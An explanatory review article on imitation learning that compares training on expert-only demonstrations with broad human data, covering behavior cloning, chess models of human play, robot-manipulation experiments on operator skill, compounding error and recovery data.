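# Training AI on Expert Demonstrations Only or on the Full Range of Human Behavior

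## What is being compared, and what does a model copy when it imitates people?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns a task from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a person (or another model) doing it. Developers train the model to act as the demonstrators did. Robots learn to handle objects this way, chess programs learn to play like club players, and language models learn to write. The method suits skills that are easier to show than to describe. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

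Anyone who builds a model that imitates people has to decide which behavior to record. Expert data includes only the best demonstrators, the successful attempts or the finished products, while broad data covers the range of human skill, including errors and corrections. Expert data looks like the obvious choice for a model that has to do a job well, but a model that has to recover from a mistake, judge how sure it should be, or predict what an ordinary person will do next may need the records that expert data leaves out.

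### Demonstrations, policies and behavior cloning

A demonstration is usually a series of pairs, each made up of a situation and the action the demonstrator took in it. For a robot, a pair might be a camera image and an arm movement. For a chess model, it is a position and a move. The model uses these pairs to learn a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

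*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as trying to approximate the policy of one or more proficient agents, collectively called the expert. The word "expert" can mislead, because much of the literature uses it for whoever supplied the data. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) calls every chess player in its data an expert, even in a dataset limited to players rated no higher than 1000 on the website Lichess, where about 95% of players are rated above that. Comparing expert data with broad data requires the narrower, everyday meaning of "expert" as a top performer.

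Behavior cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning. It uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a policy, treating the demonstrator's action in each situation as the right answer. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that this approach assumes an expert who acts optimally. That assumption is false for broad data, but the procedure stays the same because the situation-action pairs don't include labels for whether an action is good or bad.

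Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood, averaged over all pairs. For each pair, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action the demonstrator took, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A model that gave the action a probability of 0.90 scores 0.11 nats, one that gave it 0.50 scores 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 scores 4.61. The score therefore measures how well the model predicts what its demonstrators did, even when they made a mistake.

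### Pretraining and post-training

Language models learn from text by the same procedure. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the demonstrators are all the people whose writing is in the training set. Developers call this stage pretraining, and it produces a base model. Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is still imitation, but of chosen example answers. The later steps use methods other than imitation. Preference training takes pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one, while reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that earn a reward.

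The Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 models together with the data for every training stage, so outsiders can see what the models were trained on. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of material chosen to improve skills such as mathematics and coding, then a shorter stage on long documents. The fine-tuning set for the reasoning version holds about 2.3 million examples. Two other AI models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote most of the answers in it, rather than people. Preference training and reinforcement learning follow fine-tuning.

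This sequence complicates much of the evidence about language models. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), for example, compared models on a large collection of transcripts from behavioral experiments and found that post-training consistently reduced their match with human behavior. But post-training uses a narrower set of examples and usually a different objective as well, so comparing a post-trained model with its base model cannot by itself show which change caused the reduction. Studies of chess games or student programs that change only the data are smaller in scope, but they test the effect of the data more directly.

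### Three ways of being selective

"Expert data" can mean at least three different cuts through the same pile of records.

Developers who select by demonstrator keep the records of top performers, including their failures. This is easy in chess because every player has a rating. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) first trained a chess model on public games from the whole range of skill, then trained it for another 200,000 steps on broadcast games to adapt it to elite play. Developers can also use ratings to select games at any other level, which is how researchers get models of weak and mid-level players.

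Selection by attempt keeps successful attempts, whoever produced them. For part of the Olmo 3 fine-tuning data, Ettinger and colleagues had QwQ-32B write up to 16 answers to each programming problem and kept those that passed automatic tests. Choosing QwQ-32B was already a selection by demonstrator. Selecting by attempt and selecting by demonstrator can keep different data. A filter for won chess games would keep a novice's win, along with any blunders the opponent failed to punish, and discard a grandmaster's narrow loss.

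Selection by product keeps the finished work and drops the drafts, dead ends and repairs. *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces* (Ross, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of this with data from Pencil Code, a free website where students learn to program. Each trace records, in order, the versions of a program that one student ran, ending with the last. The researchers trained one model on full traces and another on only the last versions, keeping the students and assignments the same. They also cut the trace data down to the same number of unique tokens as the set of final programs. At one billion parameters, the model trained on traces still produced final programs closer to what the students had written, scoring 0.284 against 0.262 on BLEU, a measure of textual overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The gain is modest, but it appears on final programs, which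 were all the other model had trained on.

Ordinary pretraining text is already selected by product before anyone filters it, since few people publish their false starts. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) describes web text as "the compressed final outcome of a verbose human thought process". A web crawl is therefore rather narrow by product, though it is broad by demonstrator because both novices and experts publish. Developers usually add a quality filter, a rule or classifier that decides which documents stay in a training set. It typically scores the document itself, which is only indirect evidence of who wrote it or how many attempts it took.

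### Three aims

The best training data also depend on what the model is for. Its purpose may be to perform as well as possible, for example by winning games, finishing tasks or giving correct answers. It may instead be to reproduce the human distribution, so that each behavior appears as often as it does among people, or to predict a particular person's behavior.

Chess clearly shows that playing well is different from playing like a human. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) tried to predict the move a human at a given skill level would play, rather than find the move one should play. Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any person, matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Limiting how far ahead it searched made it weaker, but every weakened version still matched strong players better than weak ones. The researchers then trained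 nine models, named Maia, each on 12 million games from one band of ratings. These matched between 46% and 53% of human moves, and each did best on players near its own band.

A model of a typical player is not a model of any particular player. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2020) continued Maia's training on thousands of games by a single player, which raised accuracy on that player's moves by more than 4 percentage points on average. Given 100 games by one of 400 players, the resulting models could identify the player 98% of the time. Similarly, data from elite players in general do not determine what Magnus Carlsen will do. Hanna modeled eight elite players separately, including Carlsen, and scored each model by the negative log-likelihood of its player's held-out moves, using the other seven players' models as a control.

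Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, use a thought experiment about surveys to separate these aims. If a model's predictions of how each person will answer a question are shuffled among the people, the average and spread stay the same, but each prediction now belongs to the wrong person. Fine-tuning on human answers had a similar effect on one model. Its predictions spread almost as widely as real answers (93% of the human spread, up from 63%), but they captured less of what was distinctive in each person's answers than before. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, found the opposite effect without retraining the model. Rewording the prompt as a formal survey record improved one model's agreement with individuals on a question about vaccine oversight, but worsened its match to the overall distribution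 of answers. A good result on one of these aims is therefore weak evidence about the others.

### What pooled data produce

Suppose that k demonstrators contribute equally to a dataset, and write f_i(y|x) for the probability that demonstrator i takes action y in situation x. In the pooled data, action y then follows situation x with frequency

f(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x),

where the sum runs over all k demonstrators. This average is also the policy that behavior cloning arrives at, given enough data and a flexible enough model. To see why, let g be any candidate policy. Its expected negative log-likelihood in situation x, also called the cross-entropy, is −Σ f(y|x) ln g(y|x), summed over the actions. That quantity splits into two parts. One is the entropy of f, the unpredictability of the demonstrators themselves, which no choice of g can change. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence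 between f and g, a measure of mismatch that is never negative and reaches zero only when g equals f. Training can shrink only the mismatch, so the best possible g is f. Zhang and colleagues use this result to analyze chess models, and Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, use the same split to explain why the probabilities of a model trained this way follow the frequencies in its data.

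Quality appears nowhere in the derivation. The model does not single out the best demonstrator. It does not blend actions into a compromise either: if half the demonstrators steer left around a tree and half steer right, the average policy goes left half the time and right half the time, and never into the tree. (A model that can output only a single steering angle may well do worse, so robotics researchers put effort into objectives that keep alternative valid behaviors apart.)

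To get equal weights, Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that all demonstrators face the same situations and that each is equally likely to supply any given example. Neither assumption holds in real data. Novices reach positions that masters avoid, so the average in those positions gives novices more weight. The weights also depend on the model's input. If the earlier moves of a game reveal a player's strength, the prediction can shift toward players of that strength, and developers can produce this effect deliberately by labeling their data by skill.

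### One position, three moves

In an invented example of this averaging, a chess position has three plausible moves: a good one, a common mistake and a blunder. Experts choose them with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and novices with 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. Behavior cloning produces three models, one trained on expert games, one on novice games and one on an equal mix of the two. The last two columns show each model's average negative log-likelihood in nats.

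| Training data | Good move | Common mistake | Blunder | Score on expert moves | Score on novice moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 1.48 |
| Equal mix | 0.70 | 0.245 | 0.055 | 0.48 | 1.03 |
| Novices only | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.94 |

Each model is best at predicting the people it trained on. The mixed model is second best on each group alone and best on an equal mix of the two, where its loss is 0.75 nats, compared with 0.92 for the expert model and 0.84 for the novice model.

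The expert model's 1.48 on novice moves is the sum of 0.5 × 0.105 for the good move, 0.4 × 2.408 for the common mistake and 0.1 × 4.605 for the blunder. Nearly all of it comes from the errors, which experts make too rarely for the model to give them much probability. The expert model's score on novice moves is 0.53 nats worse than the novice model's, while the novice model's score on expert moves is only 0.37 nats worse than the expert model's. A stricter filter that kept only the good moves would make this worse. Expert and novice data would become identical, and a model that fitted them perfectly would give every error a probability of zero, so its score would be infinite the first time a person made one.

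The order reverses for playing strength. A model that samples moves from its learned policy plays the good move 90% of the time after expert training, 70% after mixed training and 50% after novice training. Averaging its demonstrators' play cannot make the mixed model better than the best of them, but sampling that favors the most likely action can. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one of the ways a model can outperform its demonstrators.

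The novice row also doesn't show whether individual novices differ. Every novice might play the three moves with those probabilities. Or, out of ten novices, five might always find the good move, four might always make the common mistake and one might always blunder. The pooled data are the same in both cases, and the novice model scores 0.94 in both. In the second case, though, a model that took the player's name as input could lower the score to zero.

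### Calibration and output diversity

Calibration is agreement between a model's stated or implied confidence and how often it is right. When a calibrated model makes predictions with 70% confidence, about 70% of them come true. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes the usual measure, expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins. A model is calibrated only relative to some population. In the chess example, the mixed model's 0.70 for the good move is right for an equal mix of players but 0.20 too high for novices, while the expert model's 0.90 is 0.40 too high for novices. Calibration also depends on the training objective. The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts calibration for language models trained by cross-entropy, but that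 prediction does not extend to models after reinforcement learning.

Output diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured it by drawing 16 answers per prompt and computing, among other things, how far apart they were in meaning and how many effectively different answers they contained. A comparable count for the chess position, the exponential of the policy's entropy, is 1.4 effective moves for the expert model, 2.1 for the mixed model and 2.6 for the novice model. All the extra variety here is errors. Other tasks have many good answers, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among the correct answers alone, to separate the loss of mistakes from the loss of good alternatives.

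## Do demonstrations from weaker performers make a trained robot worse?

Researchers can compare expert data with broad data fairly directly in robotics. They can keep the task and the number of demonstrations fixed, change who gives the demonstrations, and count how often the trained robot succeeds. Most robot demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which an operator steers the robot remotely, and operators vary a lot in skill.

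Much of the evidence comes from robomimic, a set of recordings that Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. Six operators each recorded 50 demonstrations on simulated tasks. In the task Can, a robot arm moves a drink can into a smaller bin. In Square, it fits a square nut onto a rod, which takes more precision. The researchers graded two operators as Better, two as Okay and two as Worse, based on their experience, and trained policies on the 100 demonstrations from each group. Some policies used a memory of recent observations, while others used only the current one.

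| Task and policy | 100 Better | 100 Okay | 100 Worse | 100 Better + 100 Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, with memory | 66% | 45% | 39% | 73% |
| Square, no memory | 59% | 27% | 22% | 47% |
| Can, with memory | 99% | 95% | 92% | 100% |
| Can, no memory | 83% | 72% | 57% | 76% |

Replacing good demonstrations with weak ones lowered the success rate in every row. Adding weak demonstrations to good ones helped the policies with memory and hurt those without it. The last column makes the weak demonstrations look slightly better than they are, because the combined set is twice as large. With 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator, the policy with memory reached 84% on Square.

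### How many weak demonstrations equal a good one?

In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) used the same recordings to measure how many times as many demonstrations a training set needs if it includes Worse operators' demonstrations, compared with an all-Better set, for its policies to reach the same success rate. They call this ratio the data multiple, k. They left out the Okay operators and varied both the size of the training set and p, the share of its demonstrations that came from the Worse operators. They trained 768 policies on Square and 216 on Can, all with memory, and tested each from 100 starting positions. They recorded when each attempt first succeeded, up to 200 seconds, so they could score the same policy under different time limits.

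To calculate k, they fitted a line for each share p,

ln(s / (1 − s)) = c_p + β ln N,

where s is the success rate and N the number of demonstrations. The lines share the slope β but have different intercepts c_p. Setting the success rates of two sets equal and solving for the ratio of their sizes gives ln k(p) = (c_0 − c_p) / β.

On Square, with robomimic's usual limit of 25 seconds, k(1) was 1.55, so about 62 Worse demonstrations were as useful for training as 40 Better ones. With a limit of 100 seconds, k(1) was only 1.11, because the policies trained on Worse demonstrations had mostly learned to be slow. The Worse operators took 1.93 times as long as the Better ones on average, and 13 of their 100 demonstrations ran past 25 seconds. With 100 demonstrations, all-Worse policies succeeded 35% of the time within 25 seconds and 52% within 100, while all-Better policies improved only from 55%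 to 57%. A diffusion policy, a different kind of model that generates actions by gradually removing noise, succeeded 76% of the time after Better training and 75% after Worse training when it had 100 seconds.

On Can, k(1) fell only from 1.88 to 1.61 when the limit rose from 25 to 100 seconds, so most of the disadvantage came from failure rather than delay. Slowness also matters on Square, where all-Worse policies achieved 26% fewer successes per unit of running time even with the 100-second limit. Worse demonstrations also take longer to record. Guo and colleagues calculate that, at the 25-second limit, replacing Better operators on Square saves money only if the Worse ones earn less than a third of the Better ones' hourly pay.

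### The cost of mixing operators

Suppose each demonstration keeps its value when a developer pools the two groups. A Better demonstration then counts as 1 and a Worse one as 1/k(1), which gives Guo and colleagues' additive prediction for a mixed set:

1/k_add(p) = (1 − p) + p/k(1).

For a half-and-half set on Square at 25 seconds, this is 0.5 + 0.5/1.55 = 0.82, so the set should need 1/0.82 = 1.22 times as many demonstrations as an all-Better set. The measured ratio was 1.37, about 13% more than predicted (95% interval 6% to 21%). The excess stayed at 13% to 14% for every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds, even as the gap between the two groups shrank. The excess on Can was 9%.

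| Square training set | k, 25 s | k, 100 s | Success with 100 demonstrations, 25 s | Success with 100 demonstrations, 100 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Better | 1 | 1 | 55% | 57% |
| Half and half | 1.37 | 1.19 | 38% | 47% |
| All Worse | 1.55 | 1.11 | 35% | 52% |

In the last column, the mixed set did 5 percentage points worse than the all-Worse set of the same size. No weighted average of the two groups' values could produce that order. The difference has an interval of 1 to 9 points and did not appear with 24 demonstrations, so it is less certain than the 13% excess.

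A simpler possible explanation is that the usual training procedure samples long demonstrations more often, which gave the Worse operators 66% of the training examples in a set where they recorded half the demonstrations. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained another 576 policies, half of them by sampling every demonstration equally often. The excess was nearly the same, at 14% with equal sampling and 15% without.

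Pooling demonstrations also hurt performance when both operators were good. With 40 demonstrations in total, policies trained on a single Better operator outperformed those trained on both Better operators. The average difference was 0.60 in log-odds, enough to raise a success rate from 25% to 38%. The pooled set from the two Better operators needed about 40% more demonstrations than expected from each operator's results alone, and a half-and-half set from all four operators needed about 51% more. Both estimates have wide intervals, but much of the harm from mixing operators seems to occur even when none of them are weak.

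The results for pairs of one Better and one Worse operator support the same conclusion. Apart from the effect of the Worse operator's lower value, mixing the two raised the number of demonstrations needed by about as much as mixing two Better operators did. Two of the four pairs needed about 30% more demonstrations than the group averages predicted, one needed 5% more and one needed 15% fewer, but the two pairs that needed the most shared the operator whose demonstrations were worth least alone. After Guo and colleagues allowed for each operator's own value and for the extra demonstrations needed when pooling two Better operators, the four pairs showed no clear excess on average.

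### Consistency and skill

Two operators can each use a sensible method and still give conflicting examples. One may pick up the nut by its handle and the other by its side, or one may move twice as fast along the same path. With unlimited data the model could learn both methods, but with 40 demonstrations split evenly between them, it gets only 20 examples of each and may start with one operator's method and continue with the other's.

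Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, give a bound that shows why such confusion matters over a long task. Let H be the number of steps, and let d_t be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's and the demonstrator's action probabilities, in the situations the model reaches at step t. Then

distribution shift ≤ (1/H) Σ (H − t) d_t,

where the sum runs from t = 0 to H − 1 and distribution shift is the mismatch between the situations the model visits and those the demonstrator visited. The factor H − t gives early mismatches the most weight, because they have the most time to carry the robot somewhere unfamiliar. If a demonstrator's actions vary widely in a situation that appears only a few times in the data, the model will estimate them badly and d_t will be large.

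They tested this with a scripted robot on Square. In one version they added random noise to the script's actions, and in another they disturbed the robot's movement but left the recorded actions clean. In matched amounts, both kinds of noise spread the robot over the same range of situations, but only the first made the actions inconsistent. The inconsistent actions produced substantially worse policies with little data and moderately worse ones with more data, as one would expect if the noise averages out.

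The explanation fits robomimic's human recordings less well. Belkhale and colleagues measured how much actions varied between similar situations on the Square task and got 0.062 for the Better set, 0.099 for Okay and 0.061 for Worse. By this measure the Worse set was as consistent as the Better set, yet policies trained on the three sets succeeded 2% of the time for Worse, 12% for Okay and 36% for Better. The demonstrations did get steadily longer as quality fell, from 190 steps to 250 to 350. The researchers suspect that a measure of single actions misses longer-term differences, such as where an operator grasps the nut, which they noticed when they looked at the recordings. That is plausible, but it means the evidence that the Worse set is inconsistent comes only from observation by eye.

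Differences in speed are easier to isolate. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) used AgiBot World, a collection of over a million demonstrations from skilled operators on one type of robot. Their policy predicts a fixed number of upcoming actions from the current camera images, so if two operators follow the same path at different speeds, the same images have two different training targets. They trained a second model to predict the typical speed in each situation, then stretched or compressed the recorded actions to match it. They kept the variety in paths, which they regard as legitimate strategy. On four real-robot tasks, the average score (which gives partial credit) rose from 0.46 to 0.53, as much as they gained from 2.5 times the pretraining data.

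This is good evidence that inconsistency itself harms training, since AgiBot World's operators are not novices. It also fits the robomimic results, where the Worse operators were much slower than the Better ones. But Guo and colleagues did not equalize the speeds in their data, so nobody has shown that speed causes their 13% excess.

Demonstrators' habits of movement matter as well. In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022), a policy trained on 50 demonstrations of the Square task by a proficient operator succeeded 38.7% of the time. Adding more data from the same person raised the success rate to 54.3%. Adding data from another operator instead, one of the four most efficient in robomimic's group of six, lowered it to 27.3%. The researchers then removed actions that differed sharply from what the original policy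 would do in situations it already knew, and success recovered to 37.3%. The filter was based on agreement with the first operator, so it could also remove good alternative actions.

Those policies had no memory of earlier observations, which may explain why added data could do so much harm. Robomimic's policies without memory also got worse when they received extra Worse demonstrations, while the ones with memory improved. A policy with access to its last few movements has some evidence of which operator's approach it is following. Guo and colleagues, whose policies had memory, found that adding Worse demonstrations to a Better set raised success at every size they tried. Adding 40 Worse demonstrations to 40 Better ones helped about as much as adding 18 more Better ones. That difference is a reason to expect less from weak demonstrations, but not a reason for a team that already has them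 to delete them.

Another way to separate consistency from skill is to have one person give all the demonstrations. In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) had a single demonstrator control a real arm by guiding it by hand, with a virtual-reality controller and with a 3D mouse. The demonstrator was equally practiced in each method. Hand guiding gave more consistent actions and better policies on two of three tasks. On the third, which required pressing hard on a dispenser, it gave jerky, inconsistent recordings and a weaker policy. Greater consistency therefore went with better policies on all three tasks. Yet a mixture of hand-guided and virtual-reality demonstrations beat either method alone on the two tasks where they tried it, perhaps because it covered more situations, though one of those wins (75% against 70%) was by a single trial out of 20.

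In ordinary data collection, less skilled demonstrators also tend to be less consistent. *Learning Where it Matters* (2026) compared a novice with an expert on a real robot. The novice's demonstrations were longer, mixed several ways of doing the task and varied more in speed (a coefficient of variation of 0.285, against 0.185 for the expert), and the resulting policies reflected these differences. Practice can fix some of these problems. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026), novices practiced with visual guides to path, grip and pace. Their later unguided demonstrations produced more successful robots than those of untrained novices, and the trained novices kept the skill for two months.

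Consistency also depends on the policy's input. An operator may respond reliably to a cue that is missing from that input, and the actions will then appear arbitrary in the training data. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) reports that one set of novice demonstrations was the weakest of several when the policy observed the scene as a cloud of 3D points, but the strongest when it observed key points on the hand and the object. A developer who graded those operators by the first policy's success would have rejected the people whose data worked best for the second.

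A demonstrator's skill matters less when software reworks the recordings. In *MimicGen*, Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023) cut about ten human demonstrations per task into segments, adapted them to new object positions, and had the robot replay them until it had 1,000 successful attempts. Policies trained on data generated from inexperienced operators' demonstrations performed about as well as those trained on data from other operators. The method accepts demonstrators of varying skill but keeps only successful attempts for training.

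### How far the results reach

The data multiple and the pooling excess come from two simulated tasks, four operators and training sets of at most 100 demonstrations. The policies received the exact positions of objects instead of camera images. Guo and colleagues' intervals cover variation between training runs but not between operators, so four different people could give different numbers. The operators' grades are also rough, since one Worse operator's demonstrations, used alone, were more useful than one Okay operator's. The multiple may not hold for larger collections either. On Square at 25 seconds, sets containing Worse demonstrations gained less from each increase in size, and the trend implies a multiple about 31% larger at 100 demonstrations than at 12.

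The Worse demonstrations also include more examples of recovery from a slip. On Square, the Worse operators had to grasp the nut again in 19 of their 100 demonstrations, compared with 2 of 100 for the Better operators. The policies never received labels identifying the operator behind each demonstration, so they could distinguish operators only by the robot's movements. This is harder than learning from a mixed group whose members the model can tell apart.

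## What happens when a model that has seen only success makes a mistake?

Skilled demonstrators rarely get into bad situations, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover from them. A policy trained only on the Better operators' robomimic recordings, for example, has almost no examples of a badly held nut. If it fumbles the nut, it must choose its next action in a situation unlike any in its training data. It is then more likely to err again, and the second mistake can take it even further from the situations it was trained on. Researchers call this compounding error.

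### How errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a bound that Ross and Bagnell proved the same year. Let T be the number of steps in the task. Let ε be the probability that the trained policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

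cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + εT².

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to go wrong, since the probability of at least one mistake in T steps is at most εT. The other comes from the fact that a policy that has strayed may incur the full cost at every remaining step, of which there can be up to T. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound allows 10 units of extra cost. If each mistake cost one unit and had no later effect, the extra cost would be only 0.1. The bound describes the worst case, but in some tasks the cost does grow this fast.

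Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), has the expert label different situations. The developer first trains a policy on ordinary expert runs. The policy then attempts the task and gets into situations of its own making, and the expert gives the right action for each one. The developer adds these labels to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the cycle. Apart from a constant, the bound becomes

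cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + uεT,

where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner reaches. The new term u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterward. It is small when the expert can get back on course within a few steps. When a slip is irreparable, as when a robot drops a glass, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over behavior cloning disappears.

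An invented example shows how much recovery matters. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of leaving the path at each step and no way back. After 100 steps, the chance that it is still on course is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it instead has a 50% chance of returning at each step it is off the path, departures and returns soon balance, and it is on course 0.50/(0.01 + 0.50) of the time, or about 98%.

| Chance of leaving, per step | Chance of returning, per step | Average steps off course in 100 | Average steps off course in 200 |
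|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 37 | 114 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 22 | 74 |
| 1% | 10% | 8 | 17 |
| 1% | 50% | 2 | 4 |

If a model can't recover from mistakes, doubling the length of a task about triples the number of steps it spends off course, whereas with recovery the number only doubles. Even a 10% chance of getting back on course helps more than halving the error rate does. Cleaner expert demonstrations can make the model less likely to go off course, but they contain little information about how to get back.

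### What recent theory has changed

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the gap between behavior cloning and interactive methods such as DAgger is smaller than the T² bound suggests. Many researchers had taken that bound to mean that behavior cloning is inherently worse. The paper analyzed behavior cloning trained by negative log-likelihood and bounded how far the model's whole runs differ from the expert's, rather than the error at each step. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the chance that the model departs from the expert anywhere in a run shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations, however long the run is. A run that departs can fall at most T short of the expert's total reward, so the model's average shortfall grows with T rather than T². Without further assumptions, interactive methods cannot improve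 on this.

The result assumes that the model can represent the expert's policy and that one policy covers all time steps. If the expert's actions vary, error can again grow quadratically unless mistakes are recoverable. The guarantee relies on the model rarely departing from the expert's behavior, so it doesn't cover what the model does after a departure.

Robots add another difficulty because their actions are continuous. A chess model can choose exactly the expert's move, but a robot arm will nearly always miss the expert's angle slightly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these small misses can grow exponentially with the length of the task. An error that grows by 5% per step, for example, is 131 times as large after 100 steps. Their proof uses two physical systems that need different corrections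 but look the same in the expert's demonstrations. A smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert well will destabilize one of them. This can happen even when the system is stable, meaning that disturbances fade by themselves. In unstable systems, no algorithm that learns only from the expert's runs can rule out this failure.

These are worst cases. When Foster and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, its performance relative to the expert did not get worse as the task got longer. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that plain behavior cloning avoids the problem if the expert's runs are spread widely enough over nearby situations.

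*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) turned this into two practical methods. In a stable system, the policy only needs to predict several actions at a time and carry them out before looking again. In other systems, developers can add random noise to the expert's actions as the robot carries them out, so the expert must keep correcting small deviations. The researchers proved that this prevents errors from growing exponentially, without having to question the expert repeatedly as DAgger does. The demonstrator is just as skilled, but the recordings now include situations that an undisturbed expert would have avoided.

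### Adding recoveries to robot data

Robotics researchers have also recorded recoveries on purpose. In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for four tabletop tasks on real robots: inserting a cup brush, sweeping a table, placing a round disk and stacking cubes. For each recovery, an operator set up a failed state, then steered the robot out of it and through the rest of the task. The researchers also filmed people recovering from failed states with their own hands, which produced about ten times as many recordings per hour. On each task, they tested each policy 20 times from a normal start and 20 times from a failed state.

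| Training data | Success from normal start | Success from failed state |
|---|---|---|
| 50 robot successes | 37.5% | 0% |
| The same + 300 human successes | 45.0% | 0% |
| The same 50 + 300 human recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| The same 50 + 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| 50 robot successes + 50 robot recoveries + 300 human successes | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| 50 robot successes + 50 robot recoveries + 300 human recoveries | 71.2% | 71.2% |
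| The same, with the full EgoRecovery method | 80.0% | 85.0% |

Policies trained only on successes never recovered, even with 300 extra human demonstrations. Adding 50 robot demonstrations of recovery raised the success rate above 50% when the robot started from a failed state. It also raised the success rate from normal starts, presumably because robots make mistakes during ordinary attempts too. Some of that gain may come from having twice as many robot demonstrations, since the comparison didn't include a policy trained on 100 robot successes.

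Recordings of human recoveries helped little without robot ones, because a hand and a gripper need different movements. The full method uses the human recordings to learn when a correction is needed and how large it should be, and learns the movements from the robot data. The failed states in the test were similar in kind to those in training, so the results do not cover unfamiliar types of failure.

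Developers can also use a policy's own deviations to find useful recoveries. In *RESample* (Xue, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a trained policy tries several continuations at delicate moments such as grasping and placing, and the method keeps those that stray from the demonstrations and then return. Adding them to the training data raised a diffusion policy's average success from 77% to 89% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, and from 40% to 56.3% on four real-world tasks. The augmented policies also received extra training, which may explain part of the gain. Stronger policies had less room to improve, and π0, a large pretrained robot model, gained only 2 percentage points. The best training mix was about 20% recovery data, and larger shares lowered performance.

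Xue and colleagues compared ways of choosing the extra training data on one group of LIBERO tasks. The original policy succeeded 68.5% of the time. Adding runs disturbed by random actions raised this to 73.0%, adding ordinary runs by the policy raised it to 74.8%, and adding selected recoveries from mistakes the policy was likely to make raised it to 76.5%. The selected recoveries helped most, but the margins are small. The method's success rate on the same group of tasks is 89.0% in the paper's main results, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

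In *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning*, Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026) started from a single demonstration of a two-armed task. They varied the movements in a physics simulator and kept runs that strayed from the original but still succeeded, favoring deviations that were neither trivial nor almost certain to fail. Their comparison policy learned from copies of the demonstration adapted to new object positions, as in MimicGen. On the hardest task, flipping a large box in under half a second, the policy trained on the varied runs succeeded 93% of the time in simulation and 82% on the real robot, compared with 38% and 35% for the comparison policy. Adding more runs did not reliably help unless the researchers also removed near-duplicates.

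All the retained runs ended in success. A filter that selects attempts only by whether they succeeded can therefore keep many recoveries from mistakes, but a filter that also requires smooth or quick execution would remove those recoveries.

### Failures without a correction

A recording that ends in failure has a different effect, because behavior cloning trains the model to copy what the operator did, including a missed grasp the operator never corrected. The recording shows an unfamiliar situation but no useful way to respond to it.

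Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026), in *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?*, compared training with and without failed demonstrations on a simulated cube-lifting task. A standard policy trained on 50 successes succeeded 71.0% of the time. Adding 50 failures left the average almost unchanged at 71.6%, but increased the standard deviation between training runs from 3.4 to 5.2 percentage points. They argue that successes and failures follow different patterns of action, which can destabilize training when a model learns from both without distinguishing them.

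The researchers then gave each demonstration its own learned code and trained the model to separate the codes of successes from those of failures. When the model was later run, it received the code of a successful demonstration with a similar starting image. The success rate rose to 77.8% with all 50 failures and to 79.4% with only the ten most similar to successes, but was 71.8% with the ten least similar. Near misses therefore seem to be the useful failures, though with five training runs per condition, the differences are quite uncertain.

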